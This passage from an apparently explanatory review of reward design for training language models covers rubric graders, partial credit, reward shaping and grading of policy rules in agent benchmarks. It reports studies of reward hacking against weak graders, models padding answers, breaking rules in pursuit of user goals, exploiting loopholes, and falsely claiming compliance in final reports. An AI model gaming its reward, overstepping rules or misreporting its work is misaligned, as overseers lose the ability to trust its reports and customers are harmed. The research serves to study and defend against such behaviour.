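$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Field | Weak grader, first check to last | Strong grader |
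|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The 65% covers only criteria that the model had just begun to get credit for, so the share of all credits that were wrong could be different. This exploitation rate can also rise simply because genuine improvements are running out. But the medical answers did get worse by another measure. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the score rose higher and stayed near its peak. More capable models did not avoid the problem, as the exploitation rate rose similarly under the weak grader in models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

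The panel also makes mistakes. In a separate test, its members agreed with experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. The strong training grader did about equally well on that test, so some of the credits that the panel counted as wrong in that grader's runs may have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 wrong credits and found three recurring failures. The examples here apply them to the factory report:

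- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for the machine with the most delays and its total lost time. The report gives only the machine, and the grader accepts it.
- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The report has to say that a worn bearing stopped the machine. It mentions the bearing and the stoppage separately, and the grader fills in the connection.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The report has to recommend replacing the bearing every six months. It recommends regular maintenance, and the grader treats that as equivalent.

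The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting a criterion that has several parts into separate ones should reduce errors of the first type. The other two types depend more on how carefully the grader reads.

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a decline to any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases. In each run, outputs with one chosen feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself, earned an extra 0.5. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, beginning between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature was already common in good outputs. Training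 on medical questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, so one consistent bias can more than cancel the benefit of training.

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper warning sign that training should stop. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated the probability the same model would assign to those answers without the rubric. The answers become more probable as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop.

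### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader cannot penalize a fault the rubric doesn't cover. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

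The comparison without the rubric scored several qualities from 1 to 7. The average changes after training were:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer should include, but nearly impossible to list every way it could be false, misleading or padded. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became 2.8 times as long on average and contained more incorrect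 claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline.

The graders without the rubric also had a standard. Their instructions were to consider conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The same training run improved on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics. Some of the reversal may therefore come from switching to a standard that favors short answers. But the fall in factual correctness is harder to explain this way, and HealthBench itself gives most of its weight to what an answer includes.

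The two problems need different tests and different solutions:

| Problem | Example | How to detect it | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader misreads the rubric | It credits a cause that the report only hints at | Have a stronger grader apply the same rubric | A better grader, or criteria that each check one thing |
| The rubric omits something important | No criterion penalizes false causes added to a correct list | Compare outputs without the rubric | New criteria, especially ones that penalize errors |

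An incomplete rubric is like a formal specification that is too weak.

### Proposed remedies

Using a stronger grader is the most direct way to reduce misreadings. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it also more than halved the decline in overall quality that the panel saw without the rubric. The obstacle is cost. In tests of Rubric Dropout, a method for making rubrics harder to exploit, the reference grader cost 20 times as much as the training grader.

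*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) randomly drops 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All attempts in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. Several criteria may repeat the same requirement, so a second version drops similar criteria together. If three criteria overlap, dropping each independently with probability 50% removes all three only one time in eight, but dropping them as a block removes them half the time.

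The method reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The table gives the reference grader's scores for an 8-billion-weight model on two benchmarks that were not part of training:

| | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

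Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to step 600. To find the peak, developers need some signal other than the training reward, such as periodic checks by a reference grader. Dropout adds little overhead and seems worth using, but it cannot add a missing criterion or correct a grader's misreading.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that tries to find criteria missing from a rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, a second confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would pass an answer that also places Paris in Asia, so the revised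 rubric checks the location too.

In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Training with them gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings. RubricArmor is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses omissions, and the gains are useful. But its rubrics failed to favor the better answer in nearly a quarter of cases, and the process can repair only the defects that a model recognizes. The attacks also come before training, so they may miss tricks that the model discovers later.

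Changing the rubric during training could address those later tricks. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that fixed rubrics miss behaviors that emerge as a model changes, and they suggest updating rubrics as a next step. Jia and colleagues' pairwise method already does something similar by writing new criteria for every comparison. If training produces a new kind of padding, a difference in padding between two outputs can become a criterion. But a false claim that appears in both outputs will not show up as a difference.

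Changing a rubric's criteria makes progress harder to measure, because a rising score could mean better outputs or easier criteria. Developers would need a fixed reference test outside training to tell the two apart. If similar models write the criteria, grade the outputs and review the rubric, all of them may miss the same faults.

### Grading by hand

Human graders can catch errors that the models share, and Epoch AI has used human graders to evaluate models on its own work. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (summarized by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when judged by the standards for human work.

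Newer models have improved, but unevenly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported hand-graded averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to identify the main findings.

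The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias would be a poor grader for such tasks because it could reward outputs for resembling its own rather than for their quality. Eleven tasks from one organization are too few to show how common the bias is, but they are closer to real long tasks than most tests of graders are.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but neither it nor the other five models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Work can therefore earn most of the available credit and still be unacceptable.

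## Partial credit

Partial credit is reward for meeting some of a task's criteria or completing some of its steps. It lets a model learn from tasks it cannot yet finish, but it can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

### Why long tasks need it

Suppose a task has 50 necessary steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it completes the whole task is

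$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. A group of eight attempts then contains no success with probability (1 − 0.077)<sup>8</sup>, or about 53%. With a pass-or-fail grader, about half of the groups therefore teach the model nothing, even though it gets 19 steps in 20 right.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same formula makes small improvements in step accuracy very valuable. The chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 14 steps if the model is 95% accurate per step, at 69 steps if 99% accurate, and at 693 if 99.9% accurate.

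Real tasks don't follow the formula closely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on workflows that send requests to simulated web services. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20 subtasks, leaving out chains that no model passed. The pass rate for chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtasks' pass rates. Part of the gap may be because few subtasks depend on earlier ones and the typical successful run needed only 14 requests.

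Other evidence suggests that steps get harder in longer tasks. Zhao (2026) found in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that two open models were less accurate on the same first steps when the task asked for twice as many steps. Models can also correct their mistakes, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. The 8% figure is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast.

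In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal but failed the task. They received zero reward, the same as attempts that achieved nothing, which wasted the information in their partial progress.

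### When a weighted sum favors the wrong answer

Partial credit on a rubric is usually a weighted sum. Suppose the rubric for the factory report has 10 points: 4 for the right conclusion about the main cause, 2 for each of two supporting analyses, and 1 for each of two minor points. Report A has the right conclusion and one minor point, so it scores 0.5. Report B has everything except the right conclusion and scores 0.6. If a group contained only these two attempts, GRPO would give B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1, as if B were correct and A were wrong.

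When a reward sums the scores for each criterion, each score adds to the total at a fixed rate, regardless of how the output does on the other criteria. A model that cannot reliably identify the main cause can therefore raise its reward faster by earning the easier points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions using GRPO with a weighted-sum reward, and tracked two HealthBench scores. "Coverage" is based on the detailed criteria for each question. "Appropriateness" is based on separate criteria, which physicians wrote and which were kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the decision right for this user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900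 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

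They then retrained the model with different rewards:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the grader | 36.7 | 34.9 |
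| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping reduces the reward for isolated easy points. If criteria are met independently of each other, the reward for improving one is proportional to the chance that the rest of its group is met. An easy point grouped with a decision that the model gets right 10% of the time is worth a tenth of what it would be if the model always got that decision right.

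Changing how the verdicts combine helped, whereas shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. But grouping the same criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum doesn't fully explain the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to faults that the rubric left out, and such faults may account for some of the rest. The effect also depends on the field, since training with a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing tasks.

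### Adding, gating and multiplying

Several scoring rules try to stop minor points from making up for a critical failure. The table applies them to reports A and B, and to a report C that misses only one minor point:

| Scoring rule | A: right conclusion, one minor point | B: everything except the conclusion | C: everything except one minor point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
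| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Required criterion: a wrong conclusion makes the score zero | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Weighted product, counting each unmet criterion as 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Discount: a wrong conclusion multiplies all other credit by 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

All-or-nothing scoring no longer favors B over A, but it also doesn't favor C over either of them. In a version of the medical experiment that put all the criteria into a single group, all the attempts in a set received the same reward about two-thirds of the time.

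Multiplying the criterion scores sounds stricter than adding them, but it does not help here. Let each criterion's score *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the report meets it and some small number *ε* if not. With the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* as exponents and *W* as their total, the product is

$$\prod_i s_i^{\,w_i/W} = \varepsilon^{\,(\text{weight of unmet criteria})/W}$$

This depends only on the total weight of the unmet criteria, so it ranks reports as the sum does. B misses 4 points and A misses 5, so B still ranks higher. If *ε* is zero, the product becomes all-or-nothing. Multiplication solves the problem only if the critical criterion scales the credit for the others, as in the last row of the table.

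A required criterion, or gate, is the simplest rule that puts A ahead of B and still distinguishes A from C. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a gate for programs that control a milling machine. The cutting path must pass a collision check before it earns any credit for the shape of the part. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, failing any mandatory criterion sets the reward to zero.

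In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using a gate that set the reward to zero if an answer failed any essential criterion or only partly met two or more of them. The average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with training on answer checks alone, depending on the training data. Their method also changed how the grader checked each criterion, so this comparison does not show how much the gate contributed.

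If no attempt in a group reaches the right conclusion, a gate gives every attempt zero and the model again learns nothing. Gates also magnify grading errors. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct conclusions, those reports lose all their credit instead of 0.4. Grading errors also compound across required criteria, just as errors in the task do. With five required criteria and independent errors at that rate, a report that meets all five would score zero about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>).

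A discount is less severe. B keeps a score of 0.12 in the table, so training can still distinguish it from a report with no merit, and A would stay ahead of B at any discount factor below 5/6. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) first map which criteria depend on which, then reduce the credit for a criterion according to how likely the output is to fail the ones it depends on. A definite failure leaves 20% of the credit if the dependency is strong and 60% if it is weak.

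They trained two small models with each rule and averaged the results over three benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Discounts | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum, which Lv and colleagues attribute to noise in the grader's verdicts. A gate should work better when a program can check the required criterion reliably, as with the collision check.

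### Rewarding milestones

On long tasks, developers can also give credit for progress along the way. The method that Wang, Yan and colleagues tested on household chores, called BEACON, does this in four steps:

1. A program detects milestones from visible changes in the simulation, such as the model picking up or heating an object.
2. It splits the attempt into segments that end at milestones. Actions in a completed segment earn credit, with more for those closer to the milestone. Actions after the last milestone earn none.
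3. The training software compares each action's credit with the average for the same segment, using only attempts that reached the same milestone.
4. It adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage from the final outcome.

A late failure therefore has less effect on the credit for sound early steps. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON succeeded on 91.4% of the chores, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. On tasks that need more than seven actions, BEACON succeeded on 92.9% and GRPO on 53.5%.

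The researchers also removed or degraded parts of the method:

| Version | Success on household chores |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% |
| Half of the milestones missing | 82.8% |
| Milestones at random points | 74.2% |
| GRPO, with no milestones | 72.8% |
| Milestone credit without the final outcome | 23.4% |

Milestones placed at random helped very little, so most of the gain came from marking real progress. The last row shows the danger of rewarding milestones alone, which Wang and colleagues say can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On a shopping simulation where milestones matched success more closely, training without a reward for the final outcome still reached 67.9%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

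These results support milestone rewards where a program can detect real progress. But a chore of eight or more actions is much shorter than hours of skilled work, and the simulator tracks exactly when an object is hot. For the factory report, a program can detect whether the model opened the maintenance records, but not whether it understood them.

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from successful attempts instead of requiring a list of them, and gives more weight to those that predict success reliably. This requires some successes to learn from. It also relies on the final grader, so if that grader accepts wrong reports, steps that commonly lead to them may count as milestones too.

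### Grading the reasoning

When a program cannot detect progress, a language model called a process reward model can grade the intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues explain that the aim is to catch correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

But models can also learn to hack the step grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, so much of the gain came from wording that the grader scored highly. In another experiment, researchers trained a model using a process reward model's scores as the reward for whole answers. The trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 71% to 31%.

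A step grader that developers train once and never update also becomes less accurate as the model's outputs change. Its training data can be unreliable too. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of graded reasoning steps, are wrong.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewards for progress can change which behavior earns the most. Suppose success earns 1 and each of three milestones earns 0.4. One approach reaches all three milestones but succeeds only 20% of the time, so it earns 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 on average. A shortcut that reaches only one milestone but succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so training would favor the first approach even though it usually fails.

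In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a case from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They assign each state *s* of the task a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. When the model moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the training software adds

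$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Here *γ* is the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. Over a whole attempt with states *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s<sub>T</sub>*, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

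If every end state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. This is the same for every attempt from the same start, so it cannot change which behavior is best. In the milestone example, let the potential be 0.4 for each milestone reached and zero at the end, with *γ* = 1. The model gains 0.4 at each milestone and loses these gains when the attempt ends. The two approaches then earn 0.2 and 0.9, as they would with no bonus. Likewise, a cyclist riding in a circle loses on the way back any bonus gained on the way out.

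Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that other bonuses for moving between states can change the best behavior unless one assumes more about the task. Even an inaccurate potential leaves the best behavior unchanged, though a bad one can slow learning. A good potential speeds up learning, and Klassen notes that the ideal one is the reward the model could still expect from a given state if it acted as well as possible.

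It may therefore seem safe to let a language model judge progress, even if it often errs. But the guarantee depends on conditions that such a judge can easily break:

- **The bonus must be a difference between potentials.** Simply rewarding every step that the judge likes does not qualify. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which attempts score higher, and that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), this kind of model-designed reward has changed the best behavior in practice.
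- **The potentials must cancel.** If the judge gives a state 0.6 when the model arrives and 0.4 when it leaves, the model keeps an unearned 0.2. The software can prevent this by storing the first score and reusing it.
- **The end must have zero potential.** *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the requirement for tasks of finite length. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a judge's score as the potential throughout, so the total bonus equals the judge's score of the finished response. It therefore differs from one attempt to another.
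- **Any change in the potential must follow strict rules.** The guarantee can survive a potential that varies over time, but not arbitrary changes in the bonus. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if developers update it along with the model.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a form that was supposed to leave the best behavior unchanged. Later work showed that the method could change it.

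Correct shaping also has no effect on the basic form of GRPO. With *γ* = 1 and zero potential at the end, each attempt in a group gets the same total bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can help only if the training method gives different steps different credit. Even then, it doesn't change which behavior is best under the final reward, so if the final grader accepts wrong reports, shaping may help the model learn to produce them sooner.

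### What a score of 0.7 means

When a score is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, 0.7 means the grader gave credit for criteria carrying 70% of the weight, not that the output has a 70% chance of being correct. If the conclusion carried 3 of the 10 points instead of 4, report B would score 0.7 and still certainly be wrong.

Developers need outside judgments to turn scores into probabilities. They could collect 200 reports that scored about 0.7 and ask experts which ones are acceptable. If the experts accept 30, another report with a similar score has about a 15% chance of being acceptable. This estimate applies only to similar tasks with the same rubric, grader and model, so it no longer applies once the model is trained further.

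An output that scores 0.7 may not have 70% of the value of a perfect one. For example, a report that identifies the wrong machine as faulty could lead a factory to replace a sound bearing and leave the worn one in place. Even if its tables are good, that report may be worth less than no report.

Even the weights can mislead if the grader gives fractional scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's real influence is its weight times the gap between the average scores the grader gives when outputs meet it and when they don't. Suppose the grader gives right conclusions 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.4. If the conclusion has a weight of 4, getting it right adds only 1.2 points on average. Including a supporting analysis with a weight of 2 adds 2 points if the grader scores it 1 when present and 0 when absent.

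Rescaling the scores to equalize these gaps can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues tried it with the model Mistral-7B as the grader, the share of groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, even though they used the true labels to rescale. One reason is that stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in those scores.

Averaging scores over many tasks loses still more information. An average of 0.7 over 100 tasks could come from 70 perfect outputs and 30 worthless ones, or from 100 outputs that each lack something essential. With pass-or-fail grades, the same average would mean that the grader had accepted 70 outputs.

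## Rules on how a task may be done

Many tasks come with policy constraints, which are rules on how the model may do them. For example, a shop may allow refunds only within 30 days, and a bank may require two signatures on a large payment. These rules limit how the model reaches a result as well as the result itself, so a model can do what the customer asked and still fail. Sometimes the rules rule out every way of doing what the customer wants, and the model should refuse.

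Tau2-bench is a common test of this ability. In it, a model handles customer service for an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. It talks to a customer played by another model, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read or change a simulated database. The model must refuse a forbidden change in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, 7 of the 114 retail tasks and 43 of the 114 telecom tasks, according to *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026).

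### Three ways to grade a forbidden cancellation

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a reservation, and the rules do not allow it. The model cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes a run like this in which three graders gave three different answers:

| Grader | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Whether the database matches the one that correct handling would have produced | Fail |
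| Transcript grader | The conversation and tool calls, as read by a language model | Pass |
| Log check | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one occurred | Forbidden change |

The final-state check comes from the original benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024), which multiplies two scores:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

One score is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and 0 otherwise. A second score is 1 if the model's replies contain all the required information. The airline tasks in tau2-bench still use this scoring rule. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) explains that telecom tasks instead test conditions on the final state. Since a March 2026 release, most retail tasks have also let a language model check extra requirements, although only 40 tasks have any. The same release changed some of the tasks, so scores from different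 releases are not comparable.

When the model should refuse a request, the expected final database is usually the same as the starting one. A model that never changed the database would therefore pass the database check on nearly half of the airline tasks, even if it didn't understand the rules.

The log check passes a run if a change was due and occurred, or if none was due and none occurred. It doesn't test what the change was, so it would pass a model that cancelled the wrong reservation when a cancellation was due. It also requires advance information about whether the task calls for a change, which comes from the benchmark's answer key. Im suggests that companies could specify this for each type of request. But the rules allow some cancellations and forbid others, so for many requests the company would first have to decide whether a change is allowed, which is the problem it gave the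 model.

### How often the graders disagree

Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly on 90 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 2,160 runs. The standard transcript grader, also GPT-4.1 mini, judged each run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of runs. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader passed a run that the final-state check failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the check.

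To find out which grader was right, two people labeled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes to the database. The standard grader passed all 11, and giving it the airline's rules made no difference. Its input had been shortened, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and stronger models:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 | Estimated agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly |
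|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the rules | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1, given the rules | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the rules | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Log check | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Final-state check | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

When given the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. Using its verdicts as a training reward would therefore leave most correct work unrewarded.

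The log check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but Im's definition of a forbidden change guaranteed this. Im counted a change as forbidden only if people judged it wrong and the answer key called for no change, and the log check tests the second condition. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which people judged that the decision to change the database or leave it unchanged was wrong. The log check caught 24 of these and the final-state check caught 40. In 25 of the 29 that the log check missed, a change was due and occurred, but its content or timing was wrong.

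There are only eleven cases, and Im was one of the two people who labeled the runs. The models handling the requests date from April 2025. Without extra safeguards, they made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs, and newer models may make fewer. The grader results are less dated because GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer, but they all come from one company's models.

The final-state check did best in this comparison, but it needs a complete answer key. An airline handling real customers doesn't have one, but developers who create training tasks can write one. The check's main weakness is then that it doesn't cover how the model reached the final state.

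### Broken rules behind a correct result

Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked this morning. The model cancels the flight without looking up the booking time. The customer is telling the truth, so the final database is correct and the run passes, but the same behavior would let a dishonest customer cancel a month-old booking.

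In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They converted the airline's rules into programs and replayed each run to check whether the model had looked up the information the rules depend on. Six models each made 200 attempts at a corrected version of the airline tasks. In 8% to 17% of the runs where a model tried to change the database, it skipped a required check but still reached the correct final state. The models most often skipped looking up a flight's status. The researchers had added the tool for this lookup, so the figures depend partly on their setup.

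A reward based on the final state gives the same score to a run that checked the customer's claims and a run that skipped the checks and happened to reach the right result. Checking takes extra steps, so training does little to preserve it unless some of the tasks involve customers who make false claims.

An agent can also reach an accepted result through a loophole. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run in which GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The researchers consider this a workaround that the rules do not allow, but tau2-bench gave the run full credit. Full credit requires the final database to match the expected one, which suggests that the benchmark's solution also included the upgrade. If so, the researchers and the benchmark's designers disagree about what the rules allow.

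### When obeying means not finishing

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios, set in seven simulated organizations, in which obeying the rules always means leaving part of the task undone. In one, a user asks the model to send a research grant payment that needs two signatures but has only one. Nobody is available to sign, so the model should do what it can, then stop and report. A program determines whether the model broke the rule by checking whether it changed something it had to leave alone.

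The researchers varied two conditions. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request pointed to. They also ran each task with and without "persistence", which consisted of instructions to keep going until the task was done and up to six automatic reminders if the model stopped early. The average violation rates for 12 open models were:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
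|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Very few of these violations happened because the model didn't know the rule. With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the model's screen. In 89% of a sample of them, the model had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The model most often justified the violation by the user's goal.

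In a sample of 178 violations, 60 of the models' final reports contained a false claim that the model had complied, and only 67 disclosed the violation. A grader that relies on the final report would miss many of the undisclosed violations.

The averages hide large differences between models. When instructed to persist, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Lee and colleagues did not test the leading closed models. They also used instructions rather than training to make models persist, so the study does not show that rewarding completion causes violations. But a reward that counts only finished tasks creates a similar pressure, because a model that correctly stops before finishing earns nothing.

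### Penalties, caps and gates

Developers can include rules in the reward in three main ways. Let *u* be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *v* be the number of rule violations the grader detects.

The simplest option is a fixed penalty *λ* for each detected violation. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) writes it as

$$r = u - \lambda v$$

Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time when it obeys the rules and always succeeds when it breaks one, and the grader detects half of the violations. "Success" here means passing the check on the result, so the violation might be a skipped approval. The average rewards are:

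- obeying: 0.6
- violating: 1 − 0.5*λ*

Violating therefore pays more whenever the penalty is below 0.8. More generally, if obeying succeeds with probability *p* and the grader detects a violation with probability *q*, obeying pays more only if

$$\lambda > \frac{1 - p}{q}$$

A penalty that works at first can stop working during training. If the model learns to break the rule in a way the grader detects only 20% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2. False alarms also raise the penalty needed. If the grader detects half of the violations but also wrongly flags 10% of attempts that follow the rule, the penalty has to exceed 0.4 / (0.5 − 0.1), or 1.

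A very large penalty for violations can make the reward for success matter too little in training. Suppose a group of four attempts contains one that obeys and succeeds, two that obey and fail, and one that succeeds through a detected violation. With a penalty of 10, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −9. GRPO then assigns advantages of about +0.74, +0.49, +0.49 and −1.72, so training pushes the model toward each failure about two-thirds as strongly as toward the obedient success. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and only the obedient success gets a positive advantage.

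A model can also learn to avoid penalties by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) calls this an "inaction trap" and reports it in training on airline tasks similar to those in τ-bench, when the penalties enforced generic rules that had little to do with success. Penalties based on the airline's own rules avoided the trap, but on average the model did no better with them than with a reward for the outcome alone. According to the paper, the rules determine which changes are allowed, but the remaining difficulty was working out which allowed change the customer wanted.

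The second option is to cap the expected number of violations and let the training software adjust the penalty. This is constrained reinforcement learning. If *θ* stands for the model's weights and *d* for the cap, the aim is

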